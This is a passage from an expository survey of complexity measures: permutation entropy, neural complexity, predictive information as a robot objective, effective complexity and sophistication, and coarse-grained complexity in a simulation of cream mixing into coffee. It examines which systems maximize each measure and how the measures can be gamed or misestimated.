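Tied values cause a different problem. Sigaki and colleagues treated equal pixels as if they were in ascending order, so every block in a flat area of colour had the same pattern. Bandt and Pompe had suggested breaking ties by adding a little random noise, which would make all 24 patterns equally likely in a flat area. A blank canvas would have an entropy of 0 under the first rule and about 1 under the second. Changing the rule could therefore move a painting that is mostly flat colour from the orderly side of the plane to the random corner. This choice could affect the styles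 with the highest scores most.

Tarozo and colleagues avoided the choice by treating ties as separate patterns, which raised the number of patterns from 24 to 75. In Ellsworth Kelly's *Red Blue Green*, a block of four identical pixels was by far the most common pattern. In a scan of Seurat's *Grande Jatte* examined at many resolutions, the share of such blocks rose from zero to 0.24 percent at full resolution, where single brushstrokes can appear as small areas of flat colour. The effect was small, and the main features of the distribution stayed fairly stable.

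### A series built to score well

A series can be designed to score high, even when the record is long and ties are treated carefully. If a list of $k$ numbers repeats forever and its $k$ windows all have different patterns, each of those patterns has a frequency of $1/k$, the others never occur, and the series lies exactly on the upper curve. With windows of six numbers and a list of 74, the series has the highest possible score.

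Such a list is easy to find. In a random list of 74 numbers, one would expect only three or four pairs of windows to share a pattern, so even the first attempt would score close to the maximum. A computer could then try more lists until it found one without repeats. The numbers have no meaning, but repeating them gives a series long enough to pass any test of record length. Reaching the maximum therefore takes little computation, and the estimate can be gamed even with unlimited data.

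This also shows that the measure doesn't treat periodic signals the way some users say it does. Rosso and colleagues' 2011 paper gives a periodic sequence as an example of perfect order with zero complexity, but the formula gives zero only if every window has the same pattern, as in a constant or steadily rising series. Strict alternation between two values scores 0.10 with windows of six. A smooth wave with many measurements per cycle also scores low, because nearly all its windows steadily rise or fall. A repeating cycle of irregular numbers can score much higher than a smooth wave, although both are perfectly predictable.

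### Classifying signals without rating them

Users of the plane can reply that it was meant to classify signals, and that for this purpose a position near the top is no better than one near the bottom. Rosso and colleagues proposed it for sorting real data by randomness. Sigaki and colleagues used it as a scale between clearly outlined shapes and blurred ones, a contrast art historians had drawn long before, and they say that such local measures can't capture everything that is distinctive or complex about art.

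The reply is convincing, although the plane's success as a classifier varies. It separated the chaotic maps from the noises well. For paintings, a classifier using entropy and complexity picked the right style out of 20 about 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for uniform random guessing. Tarozo and colleagues got about 19 percent with the same two measures and 28 percent with the frequencies of all 75 patterns.

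*On the analysis of signals in a permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2017) keeps permutation entropy on one axis but puts the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the sequence of patterns on the other. Noises lie along a line in this diagram, and most chaotic series fall clearly below it. At the same entropy, chaos therefore has a lower complexity than noise, whereas in the 2007 study it had a higher one. Either diagram can help tell the two apart, but someone trying to maximize complexity at a given entropy would choose chaos under the 2007 measure and noise under this one.

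## Neural complexity and predictive information when they are maximized

Neural complexity applies to systems of many interacting parts, whereas the complexity–entropy plane ranks single signals and images. Neural complexity is also one of the few complexity measures for which mathematicians have directly studied the systems that score highest. Similarly, roboticists have programmed robots to increase predictive information, which is another name for excess entropy.

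### Dependence between each part and the rest

In *A measure for brain complexity*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) noted that local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates differ in anatomy and physiology and do different jobs, but the whole brain works together during perception and behaviour. They therefore wanted a measure that would be high when small groups of neurons are nearly independent of each other and large groups are not.

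Their measure uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two groups of units $A$ and $B$, it is $H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$. To find the neural complexity of $N$ units, pick a group size at random from 0 to $N$, pick a random group $S$ of that size, and take the mutual information between the group and all the other units, $S^c$. The score is the average over all such choices:

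$$\mathcal{I}(X) = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{S} \frac{1}{\binom{N}{|S|}}\; MI(X_S, X_{S^c})$$

*A Probabilistic Study of Neural Complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) added the factor $1/(N+1)$ to the original definition so that the score of two independent systems taken together equals the sum of their separate scores.

A frozen system scores zero because there is no uncertainty to reduce. Independent units also score zero, because knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others. Between these extremes, the score varies widely with how the units depend on each other. If 100 units all copy one fair coin, any group determines the rest, but they share only 1 bit, so the score is 0.98 bits. If the 100 units instead form 50 separate pairs, each a fair coin and its copy, a pair contributes 1 bit whenever the random division separates its members. That happens a third of the time, so the score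 is 16.7 bits.

### The ceiling of one quarter

Let $x$ be a system's entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible. For $N$ units with $d$ states each, Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *Approximate Maximizers of Intricacy Functionals*, proved that

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}}{N \log d} \;\le\; x(1-x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4}$$

A hundred binary units can therefore score at most 25 bits, and they can reach that only if their total entropy is about 50 bits. The expression $x(1-x)$ has the same form as Feldman and Crutchfield's corrected version of the LMC measure, but here it is only an upper limit, since independent units score zero whatever their entropy.

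The limit follows from the bounds on a group's entropy. If 100 binary units have 50 bits of entropy in total, a group of $k$ units has at most $k$ bits or 50 bits, whichever is smaller. Its mutual information with the rest is therefore at most $k$ bits if it contains fewer than half the units, and at most $100-k$ bits otherwise. The average of this bound over all group sizes is 24.75 bits.

A system could reach that figure only if every group of up to 50 units behaved exactly like independent coin tosses and every group of 50 or more determined all the other units. Buzzi and Zambotti proved that no such binary system exists at this size. But they also proved that, for any $x$, systems with enough units can get as close as one likes to the limit $x(1-x)$.

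### A random list of allowed states

Their proof uses a simple construction. A hundred binary units have $2^{100}$ possible states. If $2^{50}$ of these are chosen at random and the system takes only those, each equally often, its entropy is 50 bits.

A group of 40 units has $2^{40}$ possible patterns, and each occurs in about 1,024 of the listed states, give or take about 3 percent. An observer who saw only these 40 units would find them almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. A group of 60 units has $2^{60}$ possible patterns, about a thousand times the number of listed states. A listed state therefore rarely shares its pattern with another, and an observer with the list could work out the other 40 units about 99.9 percent of the time. The change from apparent independence to complete dependence happens within a few units of a group size of 50. The whole system scores about 24.7 bits.

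Buzzi and Zambotti proved that in any large system whose neural complexity is close to the maximum, nearly all groups with fewer than half the units are almost uniformly random, and nearly all larger groups almost determine the state of the whole system. This is an extreme form of the combination Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted, independence in small groups and dependence in large ones. However, the states themselves are random and, unlike brain areas, the units don't have specialized jobs.

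Less is known about the exact optimum for a given number of units. Buzzi and Zambotti showed that for large systems it is never unique and that it excludes a substantial fraction of all possible states. Swapping some pairs of units must also change its probabilities, because when no swap does, the score grows more slowly than the number of units and falls far short of the maximum in large systems. Because of this lack of symmetry, they expect exact optima to have no simple description.

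### Fifty coins and fifty parity checks

Specifying the random list would also take about 14 million gigabytes, because it contains $2^{50}$ states of 100 bits each. A much shorter description works just as well, as the following derivation shows.

Let 50 of the units be independent fair coins. Each of the other 50 is a *parity check*, which is on if an odd number of the coins in its own random set are on. The coins determine the checks, so the total entropy is 50 bits. A small group of units, even one that mixes coins and checks, almost always behaves like independent tosses, because each check depends on about 25 coins and the group rarely contains the units needed to predict it. A group of slightly more than 50 units usually provides enough equations to solve for all 50 coins. The average score is again about 24.7 bits.

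| 100 binary units | Total entropy (bits) | Neural complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Independent fair coins | 100 | 0 |
| All copies of one coin | 1 | 0.98 |
| 50 separate pairs of copies | 50 | 16.7 |
| Random list of $2^{50}$ states | 50 | 24.7 |
| 50 coins and 50 parity checks | 50 | 24.7 |

The sets of coins take 2,500 bits to specify, one for each combination of a coin and a check. Buzzi and Zambotti left open whether anyone could construct near-optimal systems without randomness. The parity checks don't settle that question mathematically, but in practice an ordinary pseudo-random number generator could choose the sets, so a few lines of code would specify the whole system. Producing a state takes 50 coin tosses and at most 2,500 additions. Systems very close to the optimum can therefore have a short description and need little computation to run. Separate pairs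 of copies are simpler still and reach two-thirds of the maximum.

### Evolved networks and practical estimates

Sporns, Tononi and Edelman got much more brain-like results when they searched for networks with high scores. They fixed the number of units and connections and improved the wiring with a procedure modelled on evolution. The highest-scoring networks had densely connected clusters with fewer connections between them, as in maps of the cerebral cortex.

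These networks differ so much from the parity checks partly because of how researchers calculate the score. Buzzi and Zambotti note that the numerical studies relied on Gaussian approximations and simple examples. In a Gaussian approximation, the correlations between pairs of units determine all the entropies. Any two units in the random-list system look like independent tosses, so the approximation would give it a score of practically zero instead of 24.7 bits, and a search that uses it can't find such systems. The clusters maximize the score only among networks of a particular kind with a limited number of connections.

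The approximation also makes the score easy to inflate. Two Gaussian units with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, and this amount grows without limit as one unit approaches a perfect copy of the other. At a correlation of 0.999 they share 4.5 bits, so a system of 50 separate pairs would score about 75 bits.

Calculating entropies directly from recorded states avoids the approximation but needs an enormous amount of data. For example, 1,000 snapshots of 100 independent coins will almost certainly all be different. If an analyst treats their frequencies as the true probabilities, the data look like a system restricted to a random list of 1,000 states. This is the same construction as the near-optimum, but with a shorter list. The estimated score is therefore almost 9 bits, although the true score is zero.

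### Predictive information as a goal for robots

A robot's full predictive information depends on its entire past and future, which is usually impossible to calculate. Researchers therefore often use a one-step version, the mutual information between the current sensor readings and the next ones. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, write it as the diversity of the readings minus their unpredictability:

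$$I(S_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

A motionless robot scores zero because its readings have no diversity. So does a robot that receives pure noise, because it can't predict anything.

With $n$ possible sensor states, diversity is at most $\log_2 n$ bits and unpredictability is at least zero, so the score is at most $\log_2 n$. To reach it, the robot must visit all the states equally often, and each state must always lead to the same next one. Two states can't lead to the same successor, because then some other state would never occur. The robot therefore has to cycle through all the states in the same order each time, though any order works. For example, a wheel with ten position marks that turns by one mark between readings has the highest possible score for ten states, 3.32 bits.

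### Robots without a task

Actual robots trained in this way showed more interesting behavior than turning a wheel. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) describes earlier experiments with a chain of coupled wheeled robots. The predictive information of a single wheel's sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to get around effectively.

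Martius and colleagues derived a rule that continually adjusts a robot's controller to increase predictive information over a very short time window. They tested it on the Armband, a simulated loop-shaped robot with 18 joints. A separate artificial neuron controls each joint, and the neurons can influence each other only through the robot's body. With fixed settings, the robot never travelled far. When the rule adjusted the neurons' thresholds quickly enough, the joints began to work together. The robot rolled, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls, and it stopped when the researchers switched the adjustments off.

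They also let a simulated humanoid with 17 joints move for 40 minutes in each of four environments: on flat ground, hanging from a springy rope, attached to a high bar and in a narrow pit. Each run started with the same controller parameters but one of three slightly different poses. The parameters that developed were more alike within each environment than between environments. Over short periods, the humanoid's movements followed fairly simple coordinated patterns, which changed over time and sometimes returned.

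These are good results for a rule that uses no task and no prior information about the body. They show less about the maximum itself, because the robots never settled there. In the simplest case, a single neuron with feedback, increasing the predictive information makes the current state less and less stable until the neuron jumps to the opposite state and the process starts again. Martius and colleagues prefer to call this exploration rather than learning. They left the unpredictability term out of the rule, on the assumption that the controller doesn't affect the noise. The rule therefore works by making the robot more sensitive to small disturbances, which makes its readings more diverse.

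Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006), in *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System*, used selection instead of continual adjustment. Their simulated Snakebot was a row of identical spheres connected by joints, without legs, wheels or sensors. Earlier versions had evolved for speed, and the fastest moved sideways like a sidewinder. The researchers had found that the joints were most coordinated when the robot moved fastest. This time they ignored speed and selected for high estimated excess entropy in a population of 200, calculating the estimate from the joint angles across the body and over time.

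The evolved snake robot moved with a regular gait and coped well with difficult terrain. This suggests that the information measure can replace an explicit reward for speed, at least for this body. But the designers gave evolution a useful starting point. Because gaits are periodic, they included sine and cosine among the building blocks of the formulas that controlled the joint angles. The snake also had to push against the ground to bend, so coordinated bending would often move it forward.

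### Adding predictive information to a task

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether predictive information helps robots learn a specific task. They added it to the task's reward with various weights and, for comparison, tried adding only the diversity term.

The first task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it balanced. The controller received a reward only when the pole was within five degrees of vertical. Balancing requires the pole's angle to stay almost constant, which conflicts with rewarding diverse readings. Adding predictive information still sped up learning during the first 4,000 updates of the controller, but the advantage later disappeared at most weights, and the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant. Rewarding diversity alone improved both learning speed and final performance at every weight tested.

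In the second experiment, a six-legged robot learned to walk as far as possible on a flat surface. The controller suited the task, and small improvements in walking immediately earned more reward. Neither predictive information nor diversity had a noticeable effect.

The third experiment placed a six-legged robot in a walled arena and rewarded it only for getting out. Its general-purpose controller had 156 adjustable parameters. With predictive information at a weight of 1 percent, the robot needed far fewer updates to learn to get five metres beyond the arena:

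| Height of walls (metres) | Updates without predictive information | Updates with predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

After longer training, robots with the added reward did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Diversity alone gave similar results. Zahedi and colleagues explain the faster start by noting that random changes to the controller seldom earn any task reward at first, so a goal that makes the robot try many different movements helps it find the first success. Later, the same goal competes with the task. They conclude that adding one-step predictive information to a reward in this way is not generally advisable, and suggest reducing its weight over time.

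Predictability contributed little in these experiments, since predictive information never did better than diversity alone. A robot can also act well with low predictive information. *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) gives the example of an agent that finds its way from memory when its sensors are unreliable. Its actions suit the situation but have little to do with its current readings. Adami also describes an experiment by Edlund and others in which simulated agents evolved for 50,000 generations to get through a maze that required memory. The researchers compared six information measures with the agents' success at the end of 64 runs. Integrated information, which measures how much a network processes as a whole beyond what its most independent parts process separately, matched success best, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The researchers selected agents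 for success in the maze, so the correlation doesn't show what selecting for integrated information would have produced.

### How bodies and surroundings kept robots from the trivial optimum

The robots didn't come close to cycling through all their sensor states, mainly because their bodies made it impossible. Chen and Prokopenko (2024) note in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* that sensors and actuators limit how an agent can explore, act and learn. A joint, unlike a wheel, has to turn back at the end of its range. If it sweeps back and forth through ten positions, a reading from the middle of the range doesn't show which way it is moving, so its one-step predictive information is 2.39 bits instead of the wheel's 3.32. Gravity, obstacles and the other joints limit its movements further, so raising the score usually requires coordination with all of them.

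The number of sensor states is another obstacle. If each of the humanoid's 17 joints has ten distinguishable positions, there are $10^{17}$ combinations, and cycling through them all at 50 readings a second would take about 60 million years. Having so many states also makes a direct estimate unreliable. In a 40-minute record of random joint positions, probably no combination would occur twice. Each state would then have only one recorded successor, so the movements would seem perfectly predictable and the estimate would be at its maximum. Zahedi and colleagues avoided this problem in the six-legged robots by adding up scores for 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints.

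When a body imposes few limits, the way to maximize predictive information can be as trivial as the formula implies. Chen and Prokopenko treated each magnet in a 50-by-50 Ising model as an agent whose sensor reading is the energy of its bonds with its four neighbours. They calculated one-step predictive information at many coupling strengths, using two standard rules for when a magnet flips. It was highest near the critical point under the Glauber rule, but at almost zero coupling under the Metropolis rule.

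The two rules lead to the same equilibrium but flip weakly coupled magnets at different rates. With almost no coupling, the Glauber rule flips a selected magnet about half the time, while the Metropolis rule flips it practically every time. A flip reverses the sign of the magnet's reading, so under the Metropolis rule the next reading is almost perfectly predictable. The readings are also diverse, because the neighbours point in random directions. The highest score, about 2 bits, therefore comes from a grid of magnets that hardly affect each other and flip almost every time they are selected.

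## Effective complexity and sophistication: separating regularity from randomness

All the measures described so far, including the robots' scores, depend on probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the string itself, but it is highest for noise. Several researchers have tried to correct this by splitting the shortest description into two parts, one for the string's regularities and one for its random details, and counting only the first. These measures give low scores to both constant strings and sequences of coin tosses. The strings that score highest are so unusual that nobody can produce an example.

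### A two-part code for a biased coin

Suppose a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time gives a record of a million tosses with exactly 700,000 heads. Writing the record out in full takes a million bits. A *two-part code* is shorter:

1. *State the model.* The number of heads lies between 0 and a million, so it takes about 20 bits. It defines a set, all the records with 700,000 heads.
2. *Pick out the record.* The set has about $2^{881{,}000}$ members, so the record's position in an alphabetical list takes about 881,000 bits.

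For nearly all such records, no program is much shorter than this total. Only about 20 bits describe a regularity, the coin's bias, and the rest describe chance. But other models are possible too:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of a million tosses | almost 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Records with 700,000 heads | 20 | 881,280 | 881,300 |
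| Records with 700,000 heads and the same first half | 440,700 | 440,600 | 881,300 |
| This record alone | 881,300 | 0 | 881,300 |

Three of these models tie for the shortest total, so length alone doesn't show where the regularities end. Requiring the record to be a typical member of the set isn't enough either, because every object is typical of the set that contains only itself (Vitányi, 2006, *Meaningful Information*). The usual solution is to choose the simplest model whose total is close to the shortest possible. In this example, that model is the number of heads. The measures in this family differ in what they accept as a model and in how close the total has to be.

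### Gell-Mann and Lloyd's definition

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced *effective complexity* in 1996. Informally, it is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. They model these regularities with a probability distribution, which serves as a scientific theory about the object.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned the idea into an exact definition. A distribution $P$ with entropy $H(P)$ is a good theory of a string $x$ if it meets two conditions. The string must be typical, which means that its probability is not much smaller than $2^{-H(P)}$. And the theory's *total information*, $K(P) + H(P)$, must not exceed the string's own Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ by more than a tolerance $\Delta$. The effective complexity is the length of the simplest good theory:

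$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \min\{K(P) : x \text{ is typical of } P \text{ and } K(P) + H(P) \le K(x) + \Delta\}$$

The limit on total information rules out vague theories, which have a high entropy because they allow almost anything.

In 2004, Gell-Mann and Lloyd admitted, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" They therefore let investigators add conditions that a theory must meet. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants a theory of the universe to explain why the fine-structure constant is about 1/137. This scientist rejects theories that make the value a coincidence, and will tend to find a higher effective complexity for the universe than a colleague who doesn't care about the value.

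Adding a condition can only remove theories from consideration, so it never lowers an object's effective complexity and often raises it. An investigator can therefore game the version with added conditions by declaring more of the object's properties important, without changing the object.

### Where the regularities end

Andrei Kolmogorov had presented a similar idea in 1974, as Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) recount in *Algorithmic statistics*, a survey of the field. His *structure function* gives the size of the smallest set that contains the string and has a description of at most $k$ bits:

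$$\Phi_x(k) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le k\}$$

For the biased coin, the function falls from 1,000,000 to about 881,000 within the first 20 bits of the model. After that, each extra bit of model shortens the second part by only one bit, which can be done with any set by splitting it in half and specifying which half contains the record. The model has captured all the regularities by the point where this one-for-one exchange begins.

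Moshe Koppel's *sophistication*, from 1988, uses a program as a model of a string. The program must stop on every input of a given length and print the string on one of them. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest such program for which the combined length of program and input is within $c$ bits of the length of the string's shortest description.

Without the requirement to stop, a general-purpose interpreter could serve as the model for every string, with the string's shortest program as its input, and all strings would have the same tiny score. Vereshchagin and Shen similarly warn that a program describing a set must print all the members and then stop. If it could list members without ever stopping, the set of all strings with complexity up to $k$ would be a good model for any string of complexity $k$, and every string would count as simple.

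A string's sophistication can depend heavily on the choice of tolerance. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes strings that are slightly compressible, but not because of any regularity that a simple set captures. Suppose such a string is a million bits long and its shortest program is 999,000 bits. With a tolerance below about 1,000 bits, the only acceptable model is the string itself, so its sophistication is about 999,000 bits. With a larger tolerance, the set of all million-bit strings is also acceptable, and the sophistication drops to almost zero.

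*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow introduced *coarse sophistication* in 2009 to make the measure more robust. They replaced the tolerance with a penalty. In terms of sets, their measure is

$$\min_S \{K(S) + [K(S) + \log_2|S| - K(x)]\}$$

The expression in brackets is the number of bits by which the two-part code exceeds the shortest program. An extra bit of model is now worth including only if it shortens the second part by more than two bits. The slightly compressible string scores about 1,000 bits, regardless of what tolerance would have been chosen, and the biased coin's record still scores about 20.

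### Why most things score low

Ay and colleagues proved that incompressible strings of length $n$ have an effective complexity of at most about $\log_2 n$ bits, or roughly 20 bits for a million symbols. This is because the set of all strings of that length is a good enough model, and you can describe that set by giving only $n$. The theorems in this field hold only up to terms of about this size, so 20 bits is practically zero.

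In *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2011), Ay, Müller and Szkoła extended the result to typical long outputs of every stationary process. Their model is the set of all strings that the Lempel–Ziv method compresses below a certain size. Describing this set takes only the string's length and the approximate entropy rate, however intricate the source. But the proof allows a tolerance that grows in proportion to the string's length. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the model can leave out up to 10,000 bits of structure in a million-bit string. Ay and colleagues conclude that the measure needs added conditions or other changes to reflect the complexity of the process.

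Vereshchagin and Shen present a more general theorem that covers any short program that uses random bits. The probability that its output needs a model of more than $\alpha$ bits is at most about $2^{-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the output's length. For a million-bit output, the probability of needing a model of more than 1,000 bits is negligible.

The theorem applies even if the program runs for an extremely long time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which proposes an alternative that limits computing time, gives the example of two fluids mixing. The swirls look very complex, but a program with unlimited computing time could reproduce them exactly from suitable random starting data. The laws of motion would be the model, and the swirls would belong to the random part.

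By the same reasoning, if a short program with random inputs could simulate the laws of physics, then organisms, brains and texts would almost certainly have close to zero sophistication too, even though these measures were supposed to rank them highest. Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether highly sophisticated objects appear in the real world.

### How to define a highly sophisticated string

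Such strings do exist mathematically. The following example uses Vereshchagin and Shen's construction with particular numbers.

Fewer than $2^{400{,}001}$ sets have a description of at most 400,000 bits. Those with at most $2^{590{,}000}$ members together contain fewer than $2^{990{,}001}$ strings, so they can't cover all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits. Let $u$ be the alphabetically first million-bit string that is in none of these sets.

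Any model of $u$ with at most 400,000 bits has more than $2^{590{,}000}$ members, so the two-part code takes more than 590,000 bits. But the shortest program for $u$ has only about 400,000 bits. It contains the program that runs longest among all programs of up to 400,000 bits that eventually stop. Any others still running when that program stops will run forever, so a computer can ignore them, list the sets and find $u$. The simplest acceptable model of $u$ is therefore about as long as the shortest program for $u$, unless the tolerance is about 190,000 bits or more.

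Most million-bit strings are also missing from the listed sets, but they have no program shorter than about a million bits, so the set of all million-bit strings is a good model for them. The string $u$ is unusual because it has a much shorter program, but no simple set accounts for the shorter length.

Ay and colleagues proved that effective complexity can come even closer to its limit. For every length $n$, some string has an effective complexity of about $n - \log_2 n$, apart from smaller terms. When such a string is a million bits long, its shortest program is only a few dozen bits shorter, plus or minus a constant. Its effective complexity is almost a million, while that of a million coin tosses is about 20.

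Coarse sophistication removes this absurdity. A string that is almost incompressible scores close to zero, because the set of all strings of its length fits it with only a small penalty. The highest possible coarse score is about half the string's length. If the string's shortest program is shorter than half that length, using the string itself as the model gives a score no higher than this maximum. If the program is longer, the set of all strings of the string's length has a penalty of less than half that length. Ay and colleagues showed that some strings come close to this maximum under their own coarse version of effective complexity.

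### Astronomical computing times

Finding $u$ means waiting for the longest-running of an enormous number of programs. Ay and colleagues proved that, subject to a technical condition, something similar holds for every string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold. The threshold is low, roughly the number of bits needed to state the length of the string's shortest program. For a million-bit string, it is about 20 bits plus a constant.

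The proof supposes that the string has a fast program of nearly the shortest length, $k$ bits. "Fast" can mean within $f(k)$ steps for any computable function $f$ with a short description, even a tower of exponents $k$ levels high. The string then belongs to the set of all strings that some program of at most $k$ bits prints within $f(k)$ steps. Describing this set takes only $k$ and $f$, and picking out a member takes about $k$ bits. The set is therefore a good model with a tiny description, so the string is simple. It follows that for a string above the threshold, every near-shortest program takes astronomically long to run.

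This running time is Charles Bennett's *logical depth*. Incompressible strings are just below the threshold, and a program containing the whole of such a string can print it at once. Ay and colleagues compare the sudden jump in computing time to a phase transition.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2017) relates the two measures through the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. One version of it gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping. By this standard, computing $u$ from a near-shortest program takes about as long as running the slowest 400,000-bit program that ever stops.

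### Why nobody can exhibit one

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* attributes the difficulty of finding examples to a theorem Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms can prove lower bounds on a string's Kolmogorov complexity only up to a fixed limit.

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can list every theorem that follows from some true axioms. If one of these theorems were that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a million bits, a slightly longer program could search for the first such theorem and print its string. The string's complexity would then be little more than 10,000 bits, and the theorem would be false. True axioms have no false theorems, so these axioms can't prove that any string is that complex. They also can't prove that a string has very high sophistication, because a string's sophistication is never much larger than its Kolmogorov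 complexity.

The theorem also prevents anyone from proving that a particular record of coin tosses is incompressible. But tossing a coin a million times almost certainly produces a nearly incompressible string. Tossing a coin this way doesn't work for sophistication, because random processes almost never produce highly sophisticated strings.

Vereshchagin and Shen explain that such strings are rare because a string that needs a model of $i$ bits must contain about $i$ bits of information about which programs eventually stop. No program can compute this information in general, so a random process could produce $i$ bits of it only by chance, with probability about $2^{-i}$.

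They also show that the models of such strings contain very little information about the strings themselves. Wherever the structure function drops steeply, the best model of a given length holds practically the same information whatever the string is, namely which programs stop. Suppose someone digitizes a scratched old recording and wants the best model to contain the music and leave the scratches to the random part. Two different recordings with large models of equal length would yield the same "restored" signal. Vereshchagin and Shen say this "looks like a failure", but add that real recordings should hardly ever contain such information. A real recording's model would then be tiny, and the music would count as random detail along with the scratches.

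### Two objections and what can be said in reply

The philosopher James McAllister argues that effective complexity has no unique value. For a data set, it depends on which regularities matter to the investigators. For a string with no physical meaning, he says it is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for choosing the regular part. Céspedes and Fuentes summarize McAllister's conclusion, that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information, in their response to him, *Effective complexity* (2019).

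A defender can reply that effective complexity has a definite value, up to the choice of programming language, once investigators have stated their conditions and tolerance, as Ay and colleagues' definition requires. "Arbitrary" is also too strong for meaningless strings, because the rule of taking the simplest good theory applies to them all and gives some of them intermediate values. But nobody is likely to come across the strings with intermediate and high values. McAllister is right that the formal value is close to zero for ordinary strings. Any higher value has to come from the investigators' conditions, and this dependence is acceptable in a tool for comparing theories but awkward in a quantity that everyone is supposed to maximize.

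In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) describe two fundamental problems with existing definitions of sophistication, argue that many of these definitions are unsound, and suggest that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. In *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistic Revisited*, Vereshchagin (2009) had already criticized the standard definition of the best model and proposed another.

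The best evidence for objectivity is Vereshchagin and Shen's result that four very different definitions give the same curve for a given string, apart from a simple change of coordinates and small errors. The definitions start from typicality, two-part codes, the string's position in a list of all strings up to some complexity, and the trade-off between a program's length and its running time. Vereshchagin and Shen consider the curve almost as fundamental as Kolmogorov complexity.

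This is a convincing defence of the curve, but sophistication is a single number read off it. For the slightly compressible string, a small change in tolerance changes that number from 999,000 to almost zero. Coarse sophistication is more stable, but it also depends on a choice of penalty. As the recording example shows, agreement between definitions doesn't establish that the curve describes what people mean by structure.

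### An optimum that nobody could recognize

The shortest program for a string that maximizes these measures is at least half as long as the string under the coarse version and nearly as long as the string under the plain one. Although a sentence can define a string like $u$, no short program can compute it. Any near-shortest program also takes an unimaginably long time to run.

The optimum is not repetitive either. If a random block of 1,000 bits repeats a thousand times, a good model is the set of all strings that repeat some block of that length. Describing this set takes very few bits, and the block counts as random detail. A block made of the first 128 characters of *Hamlet* would be treated the same way.

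For a string with the highest coarse score, the shortest program is about half as long as the string, but any practical compressor, such as gzip, would leave the string at about its full length, as it does with coin tosses. If a fast program could print the string from a much shorter file, the set of all strings with equally short files would be a simple model with a smaller penalty, and the score would be lower. Vereshchagin and Shen describe some of these optimal strings in which any half of the bits, together with a few dozen bits of help, determines the other half. Parity checks gave the near-optimum of neural complexity a similar property, but their pattern had a short description.

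These scores are hard to estimate even for ordinary objects. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) points out that approximating sophistication means searching over both possible models and ways to specify the object within each model at once. A simpler approach is to blur an image to remove random detail, then use the compressed size of the result as the score.

This shortcut can easily give noise a high score. Suppose a program divides a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels into blocks of 10 by 10, and labels a block "mixed" unless one colour fills more than three-quarters of it. If a separate coin toss decides each pixel, practically every block is mixed and the score is close to zero. If one coin toss decides the colour of each whole block, blurring removes nothing and the score is about 10,000 bits, although the image is still noise, with larger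 grains.

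## Structure as measured by an observer with limited computing time

Coarse noise can still affect the score when an image is blurred to remove noise before compression, as the randomly coloured blocks showed. Noise also affected the score in the best-known use of this method, a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. A newer measure, *epiplexity*, limits the computing time of the programs that describe the data instead of blurring the data.

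### Cream mixing into coffee

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the physicist Sean Carroll's question of why an isolated system seems most complicated partway through its evolution, even though its entropy keeps rising. For example, cream poured onto coffee starts as a plain layer, spreads into tendrils, and finally mixes into a uniform light brown liquid.

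In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated such a cup on a square grid of cells that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swapped a random pair of neighbouring cells with different contents. In the other, the cream particles wandered independently and could share a cell. To score a grid, they averaged each cell with those around it, rounded the averages to three shades (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and measured the size of the result after compressing it with gzip. In both versions the score rose and then fell, as they had expected.

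However, some of the rise came from the rounding. When the cream thins out gradually from top to bottom, some row of cells lies on the border between two shades. Tiny random fluctuations push each of its cells into one shade or the other, and the compressed file has to record every one. To correct this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven shades and changed any cell one shade away from the most common shade in its row to that shade. The rise then almost disappeared in the version with independent particles but remained in the other.

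They also proved that the score stays low when the particles are independent. The expected amount of cream at a point depends only on the point's height and the time, and averages over large enough squares stay close to their expected values. A program can therefore calculate the corrected picture from the grid's width $n$ and the number of steps $t$, so describing the picture takes about $\log_2 n + \log_2 t$ bits plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, this is about 27 bits plus the constant.

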